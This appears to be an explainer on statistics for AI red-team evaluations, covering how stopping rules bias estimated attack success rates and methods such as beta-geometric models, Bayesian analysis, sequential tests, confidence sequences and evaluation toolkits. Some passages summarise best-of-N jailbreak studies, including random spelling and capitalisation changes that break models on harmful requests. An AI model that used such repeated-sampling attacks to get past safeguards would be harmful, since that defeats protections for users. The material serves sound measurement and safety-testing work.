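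An evaluator who doesn't know why testers stopped can still report a range. In the ten-unit example, 4 units broke within 5 attempts, and testing on 2 others stopped too early to tell whether they would have. If the testers had continued, between 40% and 60% of the units would have broken within 5 attempts.

### A distribution for p

None of these methods can estimate success rates for more attempts than the largest cap. The mathematician Lengyel describes a result by Kolmogorov that explains why. If each attempt on a unit succeeds with probability p, n attempts can give unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. The chance of success within k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is a polynomial of degree k. So 100 attempts per unit can't give an unbiased estimate of success within 1,000 attempts unless we assume something about how p is distributed.

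A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density is p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where the constant B(a, b) makes the total probability equal to 1. The mean of p is a/(a + b). When a is small, many units have p close to zero.

For a unit with a known p, the first success comes at attempt n with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the density raises the exponent of p by 1 and the exponent of 1 − p by n − 1. Averaging over all values of p therefore gives

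P(first success at attempt n) = B(a + 1, b + n − 1)/B(a, b).

This is the beta-geometric distribution. The chance of no success in n attempts is, similarly,

B(a, b + n)/B(a, b) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

Each factor is the share of unbroken units that also resist the next attempt. The success rate at attempt n, among units that have resisted so far, is 1 minus the last factor:

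a/(a + b + n − 1).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the success rate is 25% at the first attempt, 16.7% at the second, 12.5% at the third and 4.5% at the tenth. The rate falls because weak units leave the test first, so later attempts are increasingly made on robust ones, even though no individual unit becomes harder to break. Within five attempts, 54.9% of the units succeed, compared with 76.3% if every unit had p = 0.25.

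Weinberg and Gladen proposed the model in 1986 for research on how long couples take to conceive, with menstrual cycles in place of attempts. As *Beta-geometric distribution* explains, each couple has a fixed chance of conceiving per cycle, which varies between couples according to a beta distribution. *Selective Fecundability and Contraceptive Effectiveness* describes the mechanism as a selective removal of the more fertile couples.

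To fit the model, evaluators choose the a and b that make the observed records most probable. The probability of a broken unit's record is given by the first formula, and that of a unit that reached its cap K is the chance of no success in K attempts. The estimated mean of p is then a/(a + b). Because this estimate uses every attempt, it can be more precise than the average of the first attempts. But its accuracy depends on the beta assumption, and like the Kaplan–Meier estimator, it fails if testers used outside knowledge to give up early on robust units.

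A success rate can fall from one attempt to the next because the units differ or because the rate itself changes over time. *The q-beta-geometric distribution as a model for fecundability* (2001) gives both as possible explanations for a decline in couples' conception rates from cycle to cycle. In an AI evaluation, testers may try their best attacks first, so that p falls with each attempt on every model. Records that end at the first success can't separate this from differences between models, but testers can do so by continuing after a success. If models differ and p is constant for each one, the models that broke early will keep breaking more often than the others.

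### How well the models predict results on language models

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this kind of model to explain a pattern in earlier experiments. On any single task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But averaged over a benchmark, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᶜ for some constant c. This is called a power law. (Strictly, it applies to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the unsolved share once most tasks are solved.)

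They prove that this happens when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(c−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. A beta distribution has this property with c = a. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, about 11.2% of units are still unbroken after 100 attempts and 3.6% after 1,000, so ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share only to about a third.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with results for the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems, and for several commercial models on 159 harmful requests. A related distribution fit the results well, but only after they added a third parameter for the largest possible p, which was often as low as 0.01 or 0.1. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because attackers broke it on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the curve down.

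Predicting beyond the tested range is a harder test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted beta distributions to 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts. They did this for twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. To predict the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts, their main method multiplies the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/k)ᵃ. For example, if 40% are unbroken after 100 attempts and a = 0.3, the predicted share after 1,000 is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or 20%.

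The predictions missed the measured rates by 1.66 percentage points on average. Simply inserting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ missed by 12.04 points. This method predicts no chance of success for a request that failed 100 times out of 100, but a request with a true success rate of 0.001 per attempt has a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts and a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000.

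The beta method's largest error was about 6 points. For random changes to spelling and capitalisation used against GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted a success rate of 82.5%, and the measured rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three cases, they predicted 466 attempts where the measured number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

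These results support predictions over a moderate range. Extrapolating from 50 attempts to 1,000, a factor of 20, gave an average error of 2.3 points. They don't support predictions for a million attempts, which depend on requests with a p too small for the test to measure. After 100 failures, a request with p = 0 looks the same as one with p = 0.001, but only the second can succeed, and it almost certainly will within 10,000 attempts. A beta distribution can't represent a request with p = 0, since it implies that every request eventually succeeds.

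The fitted parameters also apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that different requests may change them. False alarms by the judge are a particular danger because they keep every measured p above zero, which makes the predicted risk approach 100% even for a model that never complies.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random number of attempts for each request. The errors were larger than with equal numbers, but the beta method still did much better than the simple one. Because the numbers were random, the experiment doesn't show how the method performs when the number of attempts depends on p or on the results.

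### Units that never broke

If a unit resists all K attempts, its observed success rate is zero, but its p may not be. A unit with success probability p resists K independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/K).

The bound is 25.9% after 10 clean attempts, 3.0% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. When the number of clean attempts, K, is large, the bound is close to 3/K. Testers need 299 clean attempts to exclude a rate of 1%. Kaur gives the same number for prompts in a safety benchmark and credits the underlying method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

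The bound remains valid even if testers decide during a clean test how long to continue it. They could report a bound below the true p only after a clean run so long that it had at most a 5% chance of happening, and choosing when to stop can't make such a run more likely.

The 95% guarantee applies across all the models tested, and it can fail if evaluators later select only the unbroken ones. Suppose evaluators make up to 59 attempts on each of 100 models, all with p = 5%. About five models will stay unbroken by chance, and each will receive an upper bound of 4.95%, which is below the true rate.

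It also matters whether the attempts share a prompt. With 299 clean attempts on one prompt, evaluators can bound p for that prompt but learn nothing about other prompts. With one clean attempt on each of 299 randomly chosen prompts, they can bound the average p over the population of prompts, but a few prompts in that population could still succeed every time.

Even when the upper bound on a unit's chance of breaking per attempt is low, the risk over repeated attempts can be high. To show with 95% confidence that a unit's chance of breaking within 100 attempts is below 5%, testers need 5,841 attempts without a break.

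When failures are rare, even a large benchmark run with no failures provides little evidence about how rare they are. Kaur compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Seeing no harmful responses on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps to decide between them.

All these numbers assume that the attempts are independent. Testers often violate this assumption by sending slightly reworded versions of the same attack, which tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 300 attempts consist of 30 batches of ten, and all the attempts in a batch have the same outcome. This gives only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

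## Does a Bayesian analysis make the stopping rule irrelevant?

The beta models in the last section use each unit's successes and failures but have no term for why the testers stopped. Bayesian statisticians have a general argument for omitting that term, which holds when the recorded outcomes determine the number of attempts, N, but fails when testers choose N based on what they already know about a model.

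### One likelihood for every stopping rule

Suppose a test ends with S successes in N attempts. These outcomes, in the order in which they occurred, have probability p^S(1 − p)^(N − S). As a function of p, this is the likelihood. The testers also decided after each attempt whether to go on. If they looked only at the recorded outcomes, the chance that they stopped exactly where they did is a number c that does not depend on p. The whole record then has probability

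c · p^S(1 − p)^(N − S).

A Bayesian analysis multiplies this by a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator knew about p before the test, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior distribution. The constant c cancels in the rescaling, so the posterior is the same whether the testers fixed N in advance or let it depend on the outcomes.

The textbook example is a record of 9 successes and 3 failures, where each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the testers planned 12 attempts, there are 220 possible orders, and the probability of this result is 220p⁹(1 − p)³. If they planned to stop at the third failure, the last attempt had to be a failure, so there are only 55 possible orders and the probability is 55p⁹(1 − p)³. The first expression is four times the second for every p, so the relative support for different values of p is the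 same under both plans.

A conventional significance test gives different results in the two cases. To test whether p is 0.5, it adds up the probabilities of all results at least as favourable as the observed one. With 12 planned attempts, this means 9 or more successes, which have a total probability of 299/4,096, or 0.073. If attempts stop at the third failure, it means 9 or more successes before that failure, which have a total probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. Only the second result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, gets a posterior mean of 71.4% in both cases and a 4.6% probability that p is 0.5 or less.

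### The dispute between Bayesians and frequentists

The likelihood principle is the view that evidence about p depends on the data only through the likelihood. It implies that the stopping rule is irrelevant. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes a classic statement by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who held that a sequence of n observations means the same thing as it would if the experimenter had planned n from the start.

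The British statistician George Barnard gave an early defence of the view that the stopping rule is irrelevant. He argued that a stopping rule is an intention in the experimenter's head, which the people judging the experiment can't see. Leonard Savage recalls this argument in a discussion reprinted in *George Barnard's birthday* (2017). Savage thought the idea scandalous when he heard it from Barnard in 1952, but later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

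Berger and Wolpert (1988), in their monograph on the likelihood principle, add practical reasons for ignoring the stopping rule. Experiments end because money runs out or the experimenter has to leave for dinner, and often nobody wrote down a rule. Even a careful frequentist, who judges a method by how often it errs over repeated use, can get overwhelming data before the planned end. They must then either waste effort collecting the remaining observations or give up the guarantee on the error rate.

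They also argue from squared error. Suppose a coin toss decides whether testers make two attempts regardless or stop at the first success with a cap of two, and the record is a failure followed by a success. Under the first rule the usual estimate is 50%, and under the second the only unbiased estimate is 0%, as we showed in the last section. An evaluator who instead reports 25% for this record under both rules has a smaller squared error on average than one who reports 50% or 0% depending on the rule, whatever p is, and the estimates still average p over the two rules together. A frequentist can answer that real testers use one rule and don't toss a coin, so a guarantee that holds only over both rules is of little use to them.

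Frequentists object that ignoring the stopping rule lets an experimenter mislead people. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior announces that a model succeeds more than half the time as soon as the posterior probability of this exceeds 95%. If p is exactly 0.5, a single check after 20 attempts leads to a false announcement 5.8% of the time. Checking after every attempt up to the twentieth raises this to 16.5%, and an evaluator willing to continue forever is certain to make the announcement eventually. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) makes the more general objection that likelihood ratios measure how well two hypotheses fit the data relative to each other, but not how reliable the comparison is.

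The Bayesian's 95% is instead a guarantee across many models. If their success probabilities really follow the uniform prior, fewer than 5% of the announcements will be wrong, however often the evaluator checks. When one value is special, Berger and Wolpert give it its own prior probability. In their example, an experimenter continues until the mean of the observations is three standard errors from zero, which takes 10,000 observations. If half the prior probability is on a true mean of exactly zero and the rest is spread widely, their formula still gives zero a posterior probability of 78%.

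Barnard had narrowed his claim by 1962. He still considered the stopping rule irrelevant for choosing among specified hypotheses, but not for checking whether data agree with a single hypothesis with no specified alternative. He imagined someone testing for extrasensory perception who continues until the result reaches a significance level of one in ten thousand. He said one should look at how long this took. Estimating a success rate is closer to choosing among specified hypotheses, since the alternatives are the other values of p.

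The bias from earlier sections remains in a Bayesian analysis, but it can cancel over a population. Suppose again that half the models have p = 0.5, half have p = 0.1, and testers stop at the first success. A Bayesian who knows this mix gives a posterior mean of 43.3% to a model that breaks at the first attempt and 15.1% to one that breaks at the seventh. One success in seven attempts fixed in advance also gives 15.1%. Averaged over all models, the posterior means give the correct 30%, while the equally weighted average of the observed rates was 47.5%. But the models with p = 0.1 receive 21.2% on average and those with p = 0.5 receive 38.8%, so each group's estimates are biased towards the other group. Fixing the number of attempts in advance would not prevent this, since with exactly one attempt per model, those with p = 0.1 would receive 26.2% on average.

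Evaluation researchers disagree about whether to use Bayesian methods. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting posterior means and sampling until the credible intervals are narrow enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a toolkit built on frequentist methods, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

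### When it is safe to ignore how N arose

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analysis may ignore the process that left some data missing, and called such a process ignorable. The attempts that testers didn't make are missing data in this sense. For an evaluation, his conditions come down to two requirements:

1. The data include every outcome that the testers used to decide when to stop.
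2. Given those outcomes, N carries no further information about p.

Berger and Wolpert attach the same condition to their principle. An experimenter may stop for any reason, as long as, given the data, that reason does not depend on the unknown quantity.

Unrecorded trials violate the first requirement. Suppose testers try ten attacks on each model without logging them, then make one official attempt if any attack worked and ten if none did. In the population with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, nearly all the models that receive ten official attempts have p = 0.1, and the mean p of this group is 10.1%. An analyst who sees only the official results starts from a prior mean of 30% for these models. Logging the ten trials and including them in the likelihood solves the problem.

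The second requirement is violated when testers use outside knowledge to choose the number of attempts. Suppose they guess which models are resistant and are right 80% of the time. They make one attempt on each model they consider weak and ten on each they consider resistant. The single attempt on one model fails. An analyst who ignores N gets a posterior mean of 24.3% for that model's p, while one who accounts for the testers' judgment that the model is weak gets 37.6%. In the formula for the whole record, c now depends on p and no longer cancels.

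Equal weighting handles this case. It fails when the outcomes determine when testing stops, but the likelihood is still valid then. The two methods therefore correct for different ways that N, the number of attempts, can be informative.

The word "informative" can obscure this difference. In *Clusters with unequal size*, Hermans, Nassiri and colleagues (2018) call a size mechanism completely random if it depends on no outcomes, random if it depends only on observed ones, and non-random otherwise. They note that statisticians often call both of the last two classes "informative". Stopping at the first success is random in their sense, so a likelihood analysis can ignore it even though N is strongly related to p.

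Evaluators can sometimes meet the second requirement by including the testers' reasons in the statistical model. For example, if testers gave some AI models more attempts only because their developers had strong safeguards, a statistical model with a separate success rate for each developer accounts for that reason.

### Shrinkage with a beta distribution

In a hierarchical model, each unit has its own p, drawn from a common distribution. If that distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, multiplying its density by the likelihood gives another beta distribution, with parameters a + S and b + N − S. The posterior mean is

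(a + S)/(a + b + N).

This is a weighted average of the unit's own rate S/N and the population mean a/(a + b), with weight N/(a + b + N) on the unit's own rate. Statisticians call the pull towards the population mean "shrinkage". The table uses a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, which give a population mean of 25%.

| Record | Observed rate | Weight of observed rate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at attempt 1 | 100% | 33% | 50.0% |
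| First success at attempt 7 | 14.3% | 78% | 16.7% |
| One failure, then no more attempts | 0% | 33% | 16.7% |
| 100 failures | 0% | 98% | 0.5% |

One early success is weak evidence, so it raises the estimate only a third of the way from the population mean of 25% to the observed 100%. A hundred failures without a success bring the estimate close to the observed 0%. Suppose testers stop each test at the first success or after 100 attempts, and the units' true success rates follow the prior distribution. The pooled rate then tends to 4.3% and the equal-weight average to 38.6%, while the average of the posterior means tends to the correct 25%.

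This result depends on the prior. If the evaluator instead uses a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and testers make at most two attempts, stopping at a success, the posterior means average 38.5%, no better than equal weighting in the longer tests. With exactly 100 attempts on every unit, the same wrong prior would give 25.5%, because the data would outweigh it. If testers stop at the first success, with a cap of 100 attempts, the average is still about 33%, because more than a third of the units succeed within two attempts and so have short records. The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior for a given record, but it affects how many records are too short to correct a bad prior.

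Estimating a and b from all the units together is usually safer than assuming them. In the population with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, 30% of first attempts succeed, as do 24.3% of second attempts on the models still unbroken. With a cap of two, the beta distribution that fits these rates has a = 1.275 and b = 2.975. Its mean is exactly 30%, even though the true distribution has only two values. In longer tests, the two parameters also have to fit the later attempts, and the estimated mean can then shift if the true distribution isn't a beta.

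### Likelihood against weighting

The estimated population mean gives some units more influence than others. For normally distributed measurements, Hermans and colleagues give the weights implied by maximum likelihood, the method that chooses the parameter values under which the data are most probable. A unit with N attempts has the weight

N/(σ² + N·d),

where d is the variance of the true means between units and σ² is the variance of single measurements within a unit. For success rates, σ² is approximately the average of p(1 − p). These are the precision weights from the section on equal weighting in another notation. When N is small the weight is nearly proportional to N, as in pooling. When N is large it approaches 1/d, which is the same for every unit.

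The next table applies the weights to the two-group population, whose true mean is 30%. Testers use outside knowledge to give each resistant model ten times as many attempts as each weak one. The calculation uses the true variances, d = 0.04 and σ² = 0.17.

| Attempts at p = 0.5 | Attempts at p = 0.1 | Pooled rate | Likelihood weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.6% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
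| 10 | 100 | 13.6% | 26.9% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 29.6% | 30.0% |

The likelihood estimate is nearly right when tests are long, even though the condition is violated. It moves closer to the pooled rate when tests are short, because the model treats the weak units' high rates as noise from small samples. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are only a few attempts per unit, as in many AI evaluations.

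Hermans and colleagues ask which weights are best when size is unrelated to the outcomes. Even then, there may be no best set of weights. The weights that minimize the estimate's variance reproduce the maximum-likelihood estimate, but unlike equal weights, they depend on the variances σ² and d, which the evaluator also has to estimate.

### Adding the number of attempts to the model

If testers chose N from outside knowledge, evaluators can include N in the hierarchical model. The simplest way is to make it a predictor:

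log-odds of pᵢ = α + β · log(Nᵢ) + uᵢ,

where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) and uᵢ is the part of unit i's success rate that N does not explain. A negative β means that models with more attempts tend to be more resistant. Each unit then shrinks towards the typical rate for units with a similar N, instead of towards one common mean. The evaluator averages the resulting pᵢ with equal weight to estimate the mean over models.

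A joint model goes further and describes how the testers chose N. The posterior is then proportional to

prior(p) · g(N | p) · p^S(1 − p)^(N − S),

where g(N | p) is the probability that the testers choose N attempts for a unit with success probability p. The example in which testers guess correctly 80% of the time is a joint model of this kind. It used a known g. In practice, evaluators have to estimate g from the relation between N and the outcomes or assume it, and a wrong g can be worse than none.

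Neither version suits tests that end at the first success. Each recorded rate is then 1/N, so using N as a predictor would make identical models appear to differ. Testers often set a cap on attempts from outside knowledge and then stop at the first success. In that case, the evaluator can use the cap as the predictor instead of N, because the cap reflects what the testers believed beforehand and the likelihood accounts for the stopping.

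In an example from the last section, half the units had p = 0.5 and a cap of 10, and half had p = 0.05 and a cap of 2. With many such units, fitting a separate distribution for each cap gives means of 50% and 5%, which average to the correct 27.5%. The testers have to log each unit's cap for this to work, because a unit that broke at attempt 2 could have had either cap.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework that the UK AI Security Institute built for AI evaluations. It groups repeats by test item, items by subdomain (such as a particular coding benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding or reasoning), with the same structure for each AI model. Success rates at each level vary around the rate of the level above. According to its documentation, the software is designed for logs from Inspect, the Institute's evaluation tool.

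In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The posterior means were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all 8,025 items gives about 78%, because there are over five times as many reasoning items as coding items. Luettgau and colleagues report an overall estimate midway between the two domains, which would be about 65%. This fits the table of weights, because both domains have more than a thousand items and so count almost equally.

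With little data, the priors in this example would strongly influence the result. The prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart. Thousands of items can override such a prior, but with only one or two items per domain, the model would give both domains almost the same rate.

A second example uses 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with ten planned repeats per task. On most tasks, the AI models either passed every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model with a beta distribution of success rates for individual tasks predicted the data better than one without it. A beta distribution can represent such results because it can concentrate near both 0 and 1.

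Luettgau and colleagues say that their framework adjusts for imbalances in sampling, which it does by taking the number of attempts as given. In every equation, the count of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a known n, and none describes how n was determined. The framework can therefore handle tests that ended because of recorded outcomes, and Pilditch's optstop relies on this when it pools items that stopped at different points. The framework does not correct for testers who gave some models more attempts because of what they knew, unless the evaluator adds that knowledge as a predictor.

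This could matter for the GAIA data, which contain 789 observations for GPT-4.5-preview, although ten repeats of 165 tasks would make 1,650. If the missing runs were mostly on certain tasks, the statistical model's terms for tasks and difficulty can account for the imbalance. But if runs were more likely to crash when the AI model was about to fail, N depends on outcomes that nobody recorded, and the estimated success rate would be too high.

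## How can an evaluation stop early and still give a valid result?

Stopping a test because of its recorded outcomes doesn't change the Bayesian posterior calculated from them, but the posterior doesn't limit how often an evaluator who keeps checking will reach a wrong conclusion about a particular model. Some statistical tests and intervals do limit this error rate. They require planning for more data than a single check at a planned end would need, but they often allow testing to finish much sooner.

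### The cost of repeated looks

Suppose an evaluator plans 200 attempts to find out whether a model's success rate differs from 50%, using a conventional test at the 5% level. If the true rate is exactly 50% and they run the test once, at the end, they will wrongly report a difference about 5% of the time. If they run it after every 40 attempts and stop as soon as the result is significant, the error rate rises to about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%.

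Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 22.6% of the time. The figure for five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier attempts, so the results tend to agree.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same way. In about 14% of such evaluations, the 95% interval excludes the true rate at at least one of the five looks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting on interim results, which it calls peeking, invalidates both p-values and intervals.

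### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two specified success rates, p₀ and p₁. After each attempt, the testers calculate how much more probable the record is under p₁ than under p₀:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^S × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(N − S).

Let α be the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing p₁, and β the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing p₀. The testers then follow three rules:

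- If Λ is at least (1 − β)/α, they stop and choose p₁.
- If Λ is at most β/(1 − α), they stop and choose p₀.
- Otherwise they make another attempt.

For example, a developer may be willing to release a model if an attack works 5% of the time but not if it works 15% of the time. With α = β = 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each success multiplies Λ by 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. Three successes in a row are enough to choose 15%, while choosing 5% takes 27 failures in a row.

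The limits control the chance of error however often the testers check the results. Every record that leads them to choose 15% is at least 19 times as probable if the true rate is 15% as it is if the true rate is 5%. The total probability of these records is at most 1 if the rate is 15%, so it is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, if the rate is 5%. The same argument limits the chance of choosing 5% when the true rate is 15%.

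A test with a fixed number of attempts would need about 90 to achieve these error rates. By Wald's approximation, which is slightly too low, the sequential test needs an average of 52 attempts if the true rate is 5% and 38 if it is 15%. The average is highest when the true rate is between these two. At 9%, it is about 71, and some tests will run well past 90 attempts. The test only chooses between two rates, so the developer still needs to estimate the actual rate.

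### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Evaluators who run tests in batches can use a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks in advance. At each look they calculate

Z = (S/N − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/N)

and stop if Z is further from zero than a boundary. They set the boundaries so that the chance of crossing any of them is 5% in total if the true rate is p₀.

Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same boundary at every look. For five looks it is 2.413 instead of the usual 1.96, which means testing at the 1.6% level each time. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 starting with a very high boundary and lowering it at each look. For five looks, their boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), so it falls from 4.56 to 2.04. The table shows the observed success rate needed to conclude that the true rate is above 50%.

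| Attempts so far | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65.5% | 69.1% | 86.1% |
| 80 | 61.0% | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| 120 | 58.9% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| 160 | 57.7% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 58.5% | 57.2% |

Pocock's design stops sooner when the difference is large, but it makes small differences harder to detect at the end. With five looks, its maximum number of attempts must be about 21% higher than a fixed test's to give the same 90% chance of detecting a given difference. For O'Brien and Fleming's design, the increase is about 3%.

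Arviv and colleagues applied Pocock's approach to existing results for 206 models that process images and text. Their benchmark combined six datasets with about 14,400 questions and weighted them equally in the overall score. Testing started with 600 questions and continued in batches of 100.

About 20% of the questions were enough to estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points, and about 15% to within 3 points. Using all the questions instead of roughly half improved the precision by only about 0.1 points. This is partly because the datasets are weighted equally, so small datasets with variable results contribute most of the uncertainty in the overall score, and extra questions from the large datasets help little.

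Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models were more than 2 points apart, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it usually needed the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times as many questions. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed test is more powerful for the same number of questions.

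The method assumes that questions are independent, that test statistics are roughly normal, and that the number of looks at the data is fixed in advance. Arviv and colleagues write that users can stop for any reason without losing the guarantee, which is true at the planned looks but not if users add more looks after the last planned one. The study also left out the correction needed for comparing many pairs of models.

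Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and also concluded that sequential methods save little when models perform similarly. They consider a valid sequential rule necessary for reliable early stopping. If evaluators can't meet a method's requirements, they can continue the test or decline to give a verdict, among other options. The researchers also call for complete logs, because nobody can reproduce a staged evaluation without them.

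### Intervals that stay valid after every attempt

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. It gives an interval after every attempt, and with a probability of at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true p. A simple version for success rates keeps every p for which

B(1 + S, 1 + N − S) / [p^S(1 − p)^(N − S)] < 20.

The denominator is the likelihood of the record if the success probability is p. The numerator is the unweighted average of the likelihood over all success probabilities between 0 and 1, and B is the beta function. A value of p is therefore excluded once this average is at least 20 times the likelihood under p.

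To see why this works, we can treat the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that p is wrong. After S successes in N attempts, the gambler puts the chance of another success at q = (S + 1)/(N + 2). A success multiplies the money by q/p, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is in fact correct, the average multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

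The game is therefore fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could profit on average by quitting at 20. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, B(4, 8) is 1/1,320, so the confidence sequence's interval contains every p for which p³(1 − p)⁷ is above 1/26,400. This interval runs from 3.7% to 73.3%, while the exact 95% interval for a test with ten attempts fixed in advance runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the confidence sequence gives 16.9% to 45.7%, and the fixed-sample interval is 21.2% to 40.0%.

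The confidence sequence is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. In the earlier example with 200 attempts, the observed success rate would have to reach about 62% for the confidence sequence to exclude 50%, compared with 58.5% under Pocock's design. An evaluator who knows there will be only five looks can therefore get a narrower interval with a group-sequential design.

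Allowing early stopping also widens the interval considerably when successes are rare. After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit is 7.3%, compared with 3.6% for the exact fixed-sample interval. Evaluators can narrow the interval in this case by giving more weight to extreme values of p, which means replacing the numerator with B(a + S, b + N − S)/B(a, b). With a = b = 0.5, the upper limit after 100 failures is 5.7%. Evaluators have to choose a and b before they see any results.

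The guarantee applies to one unit with a constant p. With 100 models, some of the 100 sequences will probably exclude the true value at some point. Replacing 20 with 2,000 in the formula keeps the chance of any such error across all 100 models below 5%.

### The observed rate stays biased

The observed success rate can be biased even when the interval is valid. If testers stop at the first success and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the observed rate averages 25.6%.

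When the first attempt succeeds, the observed rate is 100% and the confidence sequence gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%. When the first success comes at attempt 7, the observed rate is 14.3% and the interval is 0.1% to 66.8%. These intervals contain the true rate of 10% in more than 99.9% of such tests.

The observed rate is also biased after Wald's test or a group-sequential design, but usually only slightly if every test includes many attempts. Evaluators who need an unbiased estimate can use an estimator described earlier, such as the average of the first attempts.

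### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's package, ends testing when a credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, called δ. With δ = 0.05, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The rule applies both to repeats of a single test question (the item level) and to all testing of a model on a task (the group level).

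For pass/fail scores, the group-level model gives each item its own success probability pᵢ, with

log-odds of pᵢ = μ + σzᵢ,

where zᵢ has a standard normal distribution and the data determine μ and σ. The group's success rate is the mean of the pᵢ. A second rule ends testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, but with the default settings it would not have ended any of the validation runs.

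To validate optstop, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full and recorded where it would have stopped them. Each had 200 items (198 in one case) and ten repeats, or about 2,000 planned attempts. Three were pass/fail benchmarks on which OpenAI models had success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing, either in whole points from 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale. Different limits on reply length produced low, middling and high scores.

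Optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The savings were largest for continuous scores (93% to 97%), because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. Among the pass/fail benchmarks, the one with a success rate near 50% needed 815 attempts, while the one near 5% needed 318.

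Pilditch also compared each item's average score in the full and shortened runs. Pooled over all nine evaluations, the difference was +0.0003, with a 97% interval of −0.002 to 0.003. This comparison covers only items the model had reached before the stopping point, so it can't detect an error from skipping the others. It also gives the most weight to the evaluations with the most precise results, so the three pass/fail evaluations carry only about 5% of the weight, judging by the published intervals.

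Two of those three were inconclusive on their own. Their differences were +0.7 percentage points (94% interval −1.0 to 2.5) and −1.1 points (−2.9 to 0.7). In both cases, Pilditch could rule out an effect larger than 5 points, which was optstop's target interval width, but not one larger than 2 points. For attacks on AI models, which evaluators usually score as pass or fail, these individual results are a better guide than the pooled figure.

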